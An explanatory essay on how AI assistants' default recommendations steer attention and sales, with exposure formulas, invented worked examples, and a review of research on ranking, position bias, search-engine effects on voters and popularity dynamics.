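# How AI Assistants Allocate Human Attention and What Their Defaults Reward

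## How an assistant's answer directs attention and money

An AI assistant is a chatbot or software agent that uses a large language model to answer questions in ordinary language and sometimes to act for the person asking. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People ask them what to buy, what to read, where to give and how to register to vote. Many of these questions have more than one reasonable answer. "Which running shoes should I buy?" has hundreds, but an assistant typically names a handful, and those are the shoes the person goes on to look at.

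The recommendations discussed here cover products, sources (the articles and websites that an answer cites or sends people to), charities, and civic information, such as voting rules or where candidates stand. A shoe company gains sales from a mention, a newspaper gains readers, and a charity gains donations. With civic information, the gain may be a vote, which is one reason people are more sensitive about it.

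Herbert Simon described the scarcity of attention in a 1971 essay, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). Information uses up the attention of the people who receive it. Their attention does not grow as information grows, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and that attention must be allocated. Hapgood's *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (2018) credits Simon with shifting the discussion from information overload, which concerns the supply of information, to attention.

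If attention is scarce, whoever filters information has power over everyone trying to get through the filter. *Push and Pull* (Wojtowicz, Jain and Vincent, 2024) applies this to the internet: past a certain size, people cannot use a body of information without curation, and curation gives influence to whoever controls the search. The paper adds that putting more information online without improving search can make the internet less useful. Editors, librarians and department-store buyers have done this filtering, and search engines have done much of it for the past quarter-century. Assistants now do some of it too, and they handle more of the steps between a question and a purchase than search engines did.

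### From the question to the purchase

When a user asks an assistant about running shoes, a shoe can drop out of consideration at several points between the question and the purchase, and the user sees very few of those points.

The first is the model's training. A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It learns to associate "running shoes" with particular brands because reviews, forum threads and shop pages mention them together. These associations are stored as numerical weights spread through the model, not in a catalogue it could read through. An assistant that answers without looking anything up can draw candidates only from these associations, so it will miss a shoe that came out after the training text ends.

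Assistants often search for documents and read them before answering, a step called retrieval, which begins with the assistant writing its own search queries. *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the model in Google's conversational search breaks one request into many related searches that run at the same time, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In Google's own example, a question about a lawn full of weeds becomes separate searches on herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. A Google executive has said that a single request can produce tens, hundreds or even thousands of searches. A question about shoes might produce searches on cushioning, price and injuries. The user writes none of these searches, and a brand that does well on cushioning but badly on price has an interest in which ones the model writes.

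To appear in AI Mode, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary search with a snippet. A small shoemaker whose site fails that test is excluded regardless of the quality of its shoes. Rijo reports that experiments by the agency DEJAN suggested AI Mode uses a faster retrieval system with lower-quality results than full Google search, though Google has not confirmed this. Google also keeps a product database, the Shopping Graph, with more than 60 billion listings, so an answer has to leave out nearly all of them however good the retrieval is.

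The model now has the question, anything the user said earlier in the conversation and the retrieved pages. It usually also has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. The operator, which is the company that deploys the assistant, can write this prompt. OpenAI is the operator of ChatGPT, while a sports retailer that puts a chatbot on its website is the operator of that chatbot, even if it uses another company's model. The retailer might use the system prompt to limit recommendations to shoes in stock, which most customers would expect, but it could also use it in ways they would not expect.

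The model forms a shortlist from this material and from what it learned in training. It can name a shoe that none of the retrieved pages mentions, or leave out one that several of them praise. Either source can put a shoe on the list, and a famous shoe may appear in both.

An assistant's wording affects which product a user favors. It can call one running shoe on a shortlist "the best all-round choice" and another "a decent budget alternative," and few readers will treat the two phrases as equal. The assistant also picks the reasons it gives. If it leads with durability, it suggests that durability is how to judge running shoes.

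The user acts last, and may follow a link, type the name of the shoe into another site, ask another question, or ignore the advice and go to a shop. Some products leave the user less to do. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which lets eligible users pay through an AI agent, and Meta's Muse, which searches for products and prepares purchases, so the user only has to approve a purchase rather than choose between shoes.

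The chances of getting through each stage of this path multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shoe has a 50% chance of appearing in the retrieved pages, a 20% chance of then making the shortlist, and a 30% chance of being bought once it is on the shortlist. It sells through this path in 3% of conversations (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3). Doubling any one of these chances doubles sales, so a seller can gain as much from better placement in the retrieved pages as from a better shoe. If any of the chances is zero, the shoe never sells through this path.

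Someone who sees only the finished answer therefore cannot tell why a shoe was left out. The searches may have missed it, or they may have returned three glowing reviews of it and the model still recommended something else. The model itself can also change without much notice. By Rijo's account, Google has replaced the model behind AI Mode several times since its launch in March 2025, and its documentation does not name the current default model. The same question about shoes could produce a different shortlist next month even if the shoes, the reviews and the person asking stayed the same.

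### Ten links and three names

A traditional search page does its own filtering, and nobody should mistake ten links for a neutral view of the market. But it divides attention differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a simple way to see this. They write the value a person gets from an ordered set of items as

U = δ₁u₁ + δ₂u₂ + δ₃u₃ + …

where uₙ is what the item in position n is worth to that person and δₙ is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much attention position n receives. For a list that people read from the top, a common choice in ranking research is δₙ = 1/log₂(n + 1). The first link then has a weight of 1, the third 0.5, the fourth 0.43 and the tenth 0.29. Attention fades down the page, but it never quite runs out.

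For an AI-written answer, Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest a cutoff instead. Everything in the answer gets a weight of 1, on the presumption that people read all of it, and everything outside gets 0. If the answer includes three shoes, the third shoe's weight rises from 0.5 on the page of links to 1, while the fourth's falls from 0.43 to 0. The gap between third and fourth place therefore grows from 0.07 to 1.

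These weights are modelling conventions, not measurements of how people shop. Real readers skim, so the first shoe in an answer may well get more attention than the third. Some users will also ask for more options and see products the first answer left out. Still, the sharp drop in weight after the last named item seems to me the right thing to take from the model, because it depends only on people not seeing what the answer leaves out.

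A list of ten links also leaves the comparing to the runner, who has to weigh up ten pages that each make their own case, while an assistant does the comparing for them. OpenAI presents this as the appeal. In a statement quoted by the business site Calcalistech, it said ChatGPT can help users "frame the decision, establish criteria". This helps people who know nothing about running shoes, but it also gives the assistant a good deal of influence, because the criteria a person accepts largely determine the shortlist.

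A search engine could reorder pages but had to deliver each one whole, whereas a language model can combine a sentence from one page with a price from another in a new text. This removes the advertising and branding around them and, often, the click that would have paid the publisher. Wojtowicz and colleagues distinguish "pull", how well a platform delivers what a person wants to attend to, from "push", how well it delivers what somebody else wants that person to attend to. With information about a runner's budget, weight and bad knee, a model can do either more precisely, so they do not treat the change as plainly good or bad for the user. On their account, which of the two improves more depends on how far the two sides' interests coincide and how accurately the platform can judge relevance for each.

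### How many people ask

OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion by the end of September 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a Russian business-news report. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* gives 900 million for late February. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* defines an active user as anyone who has sent at least one message in the previous seven days. The total may include some people twice, since Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that OpenAI's own research acknowledges duplicates from multiple accounts and devices, but the audience is very large even after a generous deduction.

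Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February. They found that 49% of adults use chatbots, 24% of adults use them daily, and 42% use them to search for information. A larger share, 60%, read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so many people read AI-written answers without using a chatbot. *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) describes a March poll by the research group Epoch AI and the survey company Ipsos. It found a higher rate of regular use, with half of Americans having used an AI service in the past week. Part of the difference may be due to what counts as an AI service. Among the AI users in that poll, 80% had used AI to look up information or get recommendations, but the question didn't separate the two uses.

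The most useful figure on shopping comes from YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 US adult citizens. Thirty percent had used AI for product recommendations at some point, another 29% would consider it, and 33% would not. This fits reasonably well with a 2025 poll reported in Cheddar's *40% of US adults have used AI for work tasks*, in which about a quarter of US adults said they use AI to shop. Companies with a commercial interest tend to report higher figures. In a survey republished by Search Engine Land, more than three in four US consumers had used AI to help with shopping in the past six months. The survey was by Exploding Topics, a trend-tracking company owned by the marketing-software firm Semrush. OpenAI's figure is lower but vaguer. eMarketer's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks* reports that an executive, speaking at an August briefing about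 selling advertisements, said 20% of ChatGPT's weekly users show "commercial intent".

It is hard to tell whether shopping with AI assistants is growing. In a Bank of America survey that Sataua reports, 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping in 2026, up from 49% the year before. Only 17% planned to use it to compare prices or deals, and 14% to get gift ideas. But in a YouGov report from the same autumn, 34% of holiday shoppers planned to use AI for Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to KPRC AM 950's *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (2026). The surveys covered different populations and tasks. Many of those who told Bank of America they would not use AI said it spoils the personal side of giving, an objection that hardly applies to buying a discounted appliance for oneself. Both surveys measured plans, and Bank of America has no data on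 whether people are actually using AI less. A fair working estimate is that a quarter to a third of American adults have taken product advice from an assistant.

News is a smaller use of chatbots. In Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, and 1% called them their main source. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. But Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* reports that use is not rising in Britain or the United States. How people use chatbots for news may matter more than how many do. A third of those who use one for news ask it how reliable a news source is, so for them the assistant both chooses among sources and judges them.

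There are few figures for the other two kinds of recommendation. Neither Pew's list of chatbot uses nor YouGov's includes choosing a charity or finding out how and where to vote. YouGov did ask whether AI tools should be allowed to recommend how people vote, and 73% said they should not, while 8% said they should.

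## What a default is and what it means for a default to reward something

An assistant's default is what it recommends when the user's request does not settle the choice. A request for "running shoes" leaves almost everything open, while a request for a red trail shoe in a wide size 9 for under $80 may leave only one candidate and almost no room for a default. Because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time, its default is a set of probabilities. If it names a certain brand in 70% of its answers to the "running shoes" request, that 70% is part of its default, and a single answer reveals little about the default.

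AI companies use the word "default" for behavior they intend. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, lists "choosing sensible defaults" among its principles. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" behavior when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference. An assistant's recommendations can differ from what its maker intends, and only the actual recommendations affect where attention and money go.

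Research on nudges uses "default" in yet another sense. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) defines a default nudge as one that preselects an option, such as a pre-ticked box, that takes effect unless the person actively chooses another. Making people organ donors unless they opt out, for instance, raises participation markedly. An assistant's advice on which shoes to buy, by contrast, has no effect unless the person acts on it. The difference shrinks when a shopping agent places the order itself, since the person then has to step in to stop it.

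A default also differs from a ranking, which orders items somebody has already collected and which a reader can usually scroll through. An assistant composes its list on the spot. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) calls language models "emergent choice architects" because they build a short list of brands that no category manager or anyone else picked. A shoemaker who wants to know which brands an assistant recommends has no shelf or ranking to inspect and can only collect the assistant's answers.

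A personalized suggestion draws on what the assistant knows about the user, such as a bad knee mentioned last week. The default settles whatever that knowledge leaves open. The distinction between knowledge and default is less clear when the assistant guesses someone's budget from the way they write. A user's instruction, such as "only trips by train", overrides the default. An operator's instruction in the system prompt is itself a default from the user's point of view, because the user didn't give it. For example, a retailer that tells its chatbot to push the house brand has created a default in favor of that brand.

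### Counting exposure and reward

Exposure is the expected attention an item receives, summed over the questions people ask and the places where it appears in the answers:

E(i) = Σ_q n(q) × Σ_k P(i in place k | q) × a(k)

In this formula, n(q) is the number of people who ask question q, P is the chance that item i appears in position k of the answer, and a(k) is the attention weight of position k, like the δ used earlier for a page of links. The inner sum comes from research on search engines. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019), which adapts a 2018 framework by Singh and Joachims, defines the attention of a position as the fraction of users who examine the item there. Researchers can measure that fraction by tracking eye movements or estimate it by swapping results. Positions are less clearly defined in prose answers. A shoe may appear in the opening sentence, a comparison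 table or a closing aside, and each of those needs its own weight.

The reward of a default for some feature is the change in exposure when an item gains that feature and everything else stays the same:

R(f) = E(i with f) − E(i without f)

A negative reward is a penalty.

In this invented example, 1,000 people ask an assistant to suggest a weekend trip without saying how they want to travel, and 300 of them ask for something cheap. Each answer has a main suggestion, which gets full attention, and an alternative, which gets half as much. The table shows how often each one is a plane trip before and after an update to the model.

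| Question | People | Plane as main suggestion | Plane as alternative | Exposure of flying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any trip, before | 700 | 40% | 20% | 700 × (0.40 + 0.10) = 350 |
| Cheap trip, before | 300 | 10% | 30% | 300 × (0.10 + 0.15) = 75 |
| Any trip, after | 700 | 20% | 20% | 700 × (0.20 + 0.10) = 210 |
| Cheap trip, after | 300 | 5% | 10% | 300 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 30 |

For every 1,000 questions, flying's exposure falls from 425 units to 240, where one unit is one person's full attention. Every answer still suggests two trips, so the other 185 units go to trains, cars and anything else the assistant now names. If one unit in ten leads to a booking, airlines lose 18,500 bookings per million questions. The people asking would have little chance of noticing, since each sees only their own answer.

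The updated model may favor shorter trips, which involve fewer planes, so these figures do not isolate the reward for flying. We can test this with a seaside town that people can reach by plane or train at the same price and in the same time, changing only the means of travel in the pages the assistant reads. If the town's exposure is 20 with the plane and 32 with the train, the reward for flying is −12. If the two figures match, the update rewards something other than the means of travel.

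A default can reward one option far more than another that is nearly as good. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), an overview of the field, points out that minimal differences in relevance scores can become large differences in visibility once items are ranked. Under one standard it describes, equity of attention, items should receive attention in proportion to their relevance, either in each ranking or cumulatively over many. An assistant that always names only the slightly better of two trips is far from meeting that standard, even if each answer is the best one available.

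### Who gains when the user has no preference

Exposure shows who gets the attention, but not whether users lose by it. Wojtowicz and colleagues put numbers on pull and push for that purpose. They call the party that does the pushing, such as an advertiser, the "advocate". The platform chooses the answer that maximizes λU + (1 − λ)V, where U is the value to the user, V the value to the advocate, and λ a weight between 0 and 1. Then

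Pull = U_λ / U₁ and Push = V_λ / V₀

Pull is what the user gets as a fraction of what the platform could deliver to the user if it optimized only for the user (λ = 1). Push is what the advocate gets as a fraction of what the platform could deliver to the advocate if it optimized only for the advocate (λ = 0).

Suppose an answer has room for one shoe. The user values shoe A at 10 and shoe B at 8, and the advocate gains 5 if the answer names B and nothing if it names A. The platform names A when 10λ exceeds 8λ + 5(1 − λ), which means a λ above about 0.71. Below that it names B, so pull falls from 1 to 0.8 and push rises from 0 to 1. If the user instead values both shoes at 10, the platform names B at any λ below 1, and pull stays at 1.

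In that second case the user's wishes leave the choice open, and the advocate settles it without making the user worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that such cases suit nudges, because a planner can get the outcome it wants without reducing anyone's control over their attention. The maker of shoe A still loses the sale, and neither measure includes that loss. Pull also depends on the information the platform currently has. An assistant with no record of the bad knee can score a perfect 1 while recommending a shoe that hurts. A high pull is evidence that the platform did not sacrifice the user's interests to the advocate's, but it is weak evidence that the advice was good.

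### Whether a default can be neutral

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, argued that default rules, framing and starting points inevitably influence people whose preferences are ill-formed, so that some form of paternalism is unavoidable. The stock example is a cafeteria, where the food has to come in some order. For assistants, the argument goes like this:

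1. Many requests leave several reasonable answers open.
2. The assistant has to respond somehow, and any response gives some items more exposure than others.
3. Exposure affects what people choose, as research on search rankings has found.
4. Where the request leaves the choice open, the user's stated wishes cannot explain which items gain.
5. So every default favors some items on grounds that the user did not supply.

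Cato Unbound, the libertarian Cato Institute's debate magazine, published an objection to this style of argument: people tend to accept a problem as it is framed, and writers who present paternalism as inevitable exploit that tendency, so readers stop asking whether anyone should be steering at all. This objection is fair against the inference from "every default has an effect" to "designers should aim for the effects they think best". The five steps support only the first claim. They also allow for degrees, since a default can give a feature a reward of 2 or 200.

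The second premise is the one to test, because an assistant has several ways to avoid picking a winner. It could refuse to recommend any shoes, for example, but the user would then go back to whatever they would have seen otherwise, which probably helps the brands with the biggest advertising budgets and the best shelf space.

Refusing can still be better for the user than recommending. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a judge who sees an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to jail or release a defendant. The judge's loss is c₁ for jailing a harmless person and c₂ for releasing someone who goes on to offend. A judge who minimizes expected loss releases anyone whose risk of offending is at most c₁/(c₁ + c₂). The model then adds a penalty, Δ, which the judge feels after releasing someone against a recommendation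 to jail if that person offends. When the algorithm recommends jail, the threshold therefore falls to c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ). With invented losses of 1 and 3 and a penalty of 2, it falls from 25% to about 17%. A judge who puts the risk at 20%, after taking the algorithm's information into account, now jails the defendant purely because the algorithm recommended it.

The recommendation has changed the judge's preferences as well as their beliefs. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that this makes people follow advice too often, and that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving none. Answering "don't know" in doubtful cases helps because it shows the judge that the case is close and removes the fear of overruling advice.

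It is uncertain how far this carries over to assistants. McLaughlin and Spiess justify the penalty partly by audits and blame, which few people buying their own shoes have to worry about, though an employee choosing software for a company might. They also cite loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, which could affect anyone who passes over the recommended shoe and gets blisters. The model does not show how large the penalty is for an assistant's users.

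### Asking the user first

Asking a clarifying question can make the answer depend on what the user wants, but somebody still has to choose the question. Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) model that choice mathematically in *Controlling the Conversation*. The three economists work at Bocconi University, Stanford and Reddit, and did much of the research while at Google Research. In their model, the platform earns a different payoff from each item and does not know how much the user values any of them. At first, the user does not know either. Each question divides the items into groups. The user learns the average value of each group and picks the group with the highest average. The platform then divides that group again, and the process repeats until one item remains.

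An invented example shows the effect. A user would value three restaurants at 10, 7 and 1, and the platform earns most from the second. The platform offers the user a choice between the second restaurant and "something else". The second is worth 7 and the other two average 5.5, so the user takes it and never discovers the one worth 10. If the platform had offered the first restaurant instead, the user would have taken it, because 10 is more than the other two's average of 4. In both cases the user chooses freely and, given the information available, correctly.

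Whatever questions it asks, the platform can never get the user to choose an item worth less to them than the average of all the options, which rules out the third restaurant. If the platform doesn't know the user's tastes, any fixed sequence of questions may earn it almost none of what it could have earned by knowing them. If it randomizes its first suggestion with the right probabilities, it can guarantee itself at least 1/(n − 1) of that amount, where n is the number of items, or a quarter with five items.

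In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares the fixed sequence to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish. Banchio sees the result as a reason to be cautious about demands for full algorithmic transparency, because a predictable algorithm is fragile. That conclusion seems too quick, because the platform's payoff is what is fragile in the model, and a user whose interests conflict with the platform's has no reason to protect it. The argument is more convincing if the payoff represents a public aim such as safety, which the model allows.

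Banchio and colleagues also ask when a platform would hide options altogether. Hiding gains the platform nothing if users can tell how good the hidden items are on average and can get them elsewhere. If users take the list at face value and stay regardless, the platform does best by showing only its most profitable item. Assistant users are somewhere in between, because they can open another tab but seldom know what an answer left out.

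*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also measured how real users react when an assistant asks them questions. The experiment gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or finding an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week wait for a lock that had to be installed within one week.

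People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing an answer, compared with 81 seconds for people who had not. They also accepted more answers unchanged, 60% compared with 46%. Some of that difference may be justified, since the answers they received fitted their stated preferences better. But they also accepted more of the faulty answers, 52% compared with 39%. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part of the decision the questions had touched on, and 43% when it was elsewhere. They reported more satisfaction with the assistant but no more general trust in it. So asking users questions can improve an answer's fit but also make them less likely to notice its faults.

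### Listing everything or choosing at random

An assistant could also name every option and let the user choose. This is impossible for shoes, with billions of products on sale, but it could work for the six candidates in a local election or the three trains on a Saturday morning. The wording would still matter. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two randomized studies with 529 people in which the recommender stayed the same and only the explanations changed. Stating plainly that a product was sustainable left choices at chance. Describing the good consequences of buying it, or what other people do, roughly doubled the odds of a sustainable choice, which would raise a 50% share to about 67%. The result for the plain statement is mildly encouraging because it suggests that flat descriptions steer people less.

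Randomizing comes closer to neutrality than anything else on this list. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) describes an ideal policy that picks at random among all the rankings with the relevant documents on top. Each relevant document then has the same expected exposure, and the rest have almost none. Suppose an assistant judges 20 shoes suitable and names three at random. Each shoe appears in 15% of answers, and the default rewards nothing among those 20, so no brand gains from being famous or having a well-written page.

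The 21st shoe gets no exposure, however, so the outcome depends on which shoes count as suitable and why. Users also lose out if some of the 20 are better than others. The argument against neutral defaults still holds in a narrower form. Even a default that treats every item in a pool equally cannot be neutral about which items belong in the pool.

### Rewards that nobody intended

Sometimes a default favors something because somebody wanted it to, as with the retailer's house brand. But training can produce the same pattern without anyone deciding on it, and OpenAI has documented a case of this.

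Developers train models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. They call the score a reward, but this kind of reward has nothing to do with exposure. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, its models from GPT-5.1 onward developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The company had unknowingly given such metaphors high scores while training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI shut off the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty score.

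A mention of a goblin in an answer about tax is easy to spot, yet OpenAI still took several versions to trace the cause. A slight preference for one hotel chain would be harder to notice because it would look like ordinary advice.

Broader habits may have a similar origin. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a paper about how language models give personal advice, hypothesizes that training on human feedback is one reason they tend to validate, hedge and avoid harm. If so, an assistant might favor the more cautious of two holidays even though nobody who trained it ever considered holidays.

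The formula gives the same reward whether or not anyone intended it, and the airline in the example loses the same bookings. Intent matters for deciding who is responsible and how to fix the problem. An operator can delete a line from a system prompt in a minute, but changing a habit from training may require new training. The distinction between intended and accidental rewards also weakens with time, because an accidental reward becomes intentional if an operator finds it and keeps it.

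A published statement of intended behavior makes accidents easier to identify. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behavior that conflicts with its Model Spec, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. This only helps if the document implies what the right behavior would have been. A general commitment to objectivity does not determine which of two equally good running shoes an assistant should name, so the assistant could keep favoring one, and no one at the company would have a rule to check that against.

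## What search and recommender research shows about rank and defaults

Researchers spent most of two decades measuring how placement influences people before people began asking chatbots for product recommendations. They studied search pages, hotel listings, music downloads and social media feeds. Several of those products have changed a great deal since, but the results are still useful as evidence about people, because someone who trusts the top of a list may well trust the first product a chatbot recommends.

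### Being seen and being chosen

To click on an item in a list, a person has to look at it and then like what they see. The examination model writes this as a product:

P(click) = P(the person looks at position k) × P(the item attracts someone who looks at it)

The first chance depends only on the position and is the attention weight a(k) in the exposure formula. The second depends only on the item and the question. *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) credits the idea to Richardson and colleagues and the formal version to Craswell and colleagues.

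*Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (Demsyn-Jones, 2022) applies the model at Thumbtack, a website where people find plumbers, cleaners and dog walkers, and illustrates it with weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.4 for the first three positions. Suppose three plumbers would attract 30%, 25% and 20% of the customers who look at them (invented figures). The table shows how many contacts each plumber would get from 100 searches when they are listed in two different orders.

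| Plumber | Attracts | Contacts with A first, C last | Contacts with C first, A last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30 | 12 |
| B | 25% | 15 | 15 |
| C | 20% | 8 | 20 |

Moving the best plumber from first place to third cuts that plumber's contacts from 30 to 12. Total contacts fall only from 53 to 47, so a marketplace operator who tracks the total could easily miss how many contacts one plumber loses because of a bad ranking.

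The raw counts from the second order also make C look like the best of the three. Dividing each count by its position's weight corrects this, raising A's 12 contacts to 30 and leaving C's at 20. To estimate the weights, Thumbtack swapped one random pair of adjacent results in some searches. It avoided shuffling whole lists because that would have given customers worse matches, and because people who notice a senseless order may stop trusting it and start reading differently.

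The model simplifies real behavior. Even when customers had viewed ten or more professionals, contacts fell more steeply down the list than Thumbtack's own estimate of quality did. One explanation is trust bias, the tendency to judge an item more favorably because it is near the top. Among customers who contacted exactly two professionals, about 30% contacted the lower-ranked one first, so people don't simply read downward and stop at the first good result.

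### Google's results in reverse

*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) tested students' trust in Google's ranking by changing the order of results while tracking their eye movements. One group saw the normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all ten in reverse. The students strongly favored links near the top even when the summaries there were less relevant. Those shown a worse order looked at the results more carefully but still did not do as well.

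An overlapping team, Joachims, Granka and colleagues, had already used the same three conditions in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005). They recruited 22 students and asked them questions such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The average click fell at position 2.66 in the normal order and 4.03 in the reversed order, so the students did react to bad results. But they also showed trust in the ranking in the swapped condition. In 36 searches under that condition, independent judges rated the second link as more relevant than the first, yet students clicked only the first link in 10 of those searches and only the second in 7. A few clicks could have changed that comparison, though the same tendency appeared in the normal order.

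Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski (2018), in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 German students. Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% when shown second and about 50% when shown last. Position predicted where the students looked better than relevance did, but relevance was the better predictor of what they clicked. Most of the students studied library and information science or a related subject, which may have made them unusually careful searchers. They also rated relevance after finishing each search, so they may have rated a result higher because they had clicked it.

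*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test outside the laboratory, with 646 Google users who had accepted $10 to use Microsoft's search engine, Bing, for two weeks. For about half of them, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results without telling them. The results people clicked had an average rank in Bing's original order of 1.6 when the page was unchanged and 5.1 when it was reversed. On a reversed page of ten results, that average would have been about 9.4 if people clicked purely by position and 1.6 if they clicked purely on content, so real users were about halfway between.

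Expert knowledge does not remove the effect either. Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2018), in *Being in the Right Place*, randomized the order of new research papers in email alerts to economists and tracked their downloads. The economists still favored papers at the top. The data did not support the usual explanations, including fatigue and the belief that a high position signals quality.

### Hotels in random order

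A shop normally puts its most appealing products at the top, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from the product's appeal. Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, avoided this problem by using data from an experiment in which the travel site Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. The data included implausible values, such as listed prices of more than $19 million a night, and about 4.5 million of the original 9.9 million observations remained after cleaning.

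Customers were more likely to open a hotel's page if it was higher in the list, but once they had opened it, its place had no direct effect on whether they booked. Rank still affects bookings, because nobody books a hotel they have not looked at. In an invented example, if 10% of customers open the top hotel's page, 5% open the page of a hotel further down, and one in 20 of those who open either page books, then 10,000 customers bring 50 bookings to the first hotel and 25 to the second. But customers who had seen the photos and the price judged the hotel on those, which is more encouraging than the trust that students placed in Google.

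### Undecided voters

The best-known claim about the power of rank comes from *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015), which reports five randomized experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. American volunteers researched the candidates on a fake search engine called "Kadoodle" (Smithsonian Magazine, *Search Engines Can Sway Undecided Voters*), and the experimenters arranged its results to favor one candidate or the other. Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. The experimenters could also disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.

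The percentages are easy to misread. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig criticized how they have circulated, including Epstein's statement that "as many as 80% of voters in some demographic groups" can be shifted. The 20% is the increase in a candidate's supporters relative to the number before searching. If 50 of 100 undecided voters lean toward a candidate before searching and 60 do after, support has grown by 20%, but only 10 voters in 100 have moved. By the same measure, a rise from 10 supporters to 18 is an 80% increase.

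It is also unclear whether the order of results itself persuades people. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people with mild opinions on debated topics a set of results that was balanced overall, and varied only how strongly the ranking favored one side. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whether or not the ranking was biased. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved toward the view most common among the results they read. If so, a biased ranking persuades people by determining what they read, and a result gains little authority from being ranked first.

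*The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, by Epstein, Newland and Tang, further supports the original finding. In experiments with 1,488 undecided voters, repeated exposure to content with the same slant shifted preferences more than a single exposure did. Epstein's own institute ran the experiments, so they are not an independent replication. They also used simulated platforms, without the friends, advertisements and news that reach voters in a real campaign. Together, the studies make it likely that search results can sway people who know little about the candidates, but they do not support a forecast that a search engine could move a fifth of the electorate.

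### How popularity feeds itself

Many lists put popular items first, so earlier customers' choices affect what later customers see. For *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a music website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the songs. Others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one, and the researchers divided this group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts.

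Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so quality alone could not explain why different songs won in different worlds. Showing download counts widened the gap between hits and failures and made it harder to predict which songs would become hits. Both effects were stronger when the website also sorted the songs by downloads. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between had a wide range of possible outcomes.

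A standard model in probability theory, the Pólya urn, shows how luck can produce such gaps. Suppose two identical songs start with one download each, and each new listener chooses a song with probability equal to its share of downloads so far. Each song's share eventually settles, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. So there is a 50% chance that one of the songs ends up with more than three quarters of the downloads.

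In a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), the researchers inverted the songs' true popularity and showed new listeners the false figures. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The very best songs recovered, which suggests that high enough quality can overcome a bad start.

### Why people keep the search engine they start with

The default search engine is the one a browser uses unless the user changes the setting. Allcott and colleagues studied how much of Google's market share comes from this setting and how much from people preferring Google. They recruited American desktop users, installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and analyzed the 1,461 who kept it for two months.

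In one study, some Google users had to choose a search engine and received instructions for changing the setting. Hardly any switched, and Bing's share of the group's searches was 2.5% at the end. A second group could earn a payment by using Bing for two weeks and then had to choose. Bing's final share of that group's searches was 22%, even though the group included people who had refused the payment. Of those who accepted $10, 33% chose to stay with Bing when the payments stopped. Many said Bing was better than they had expected.

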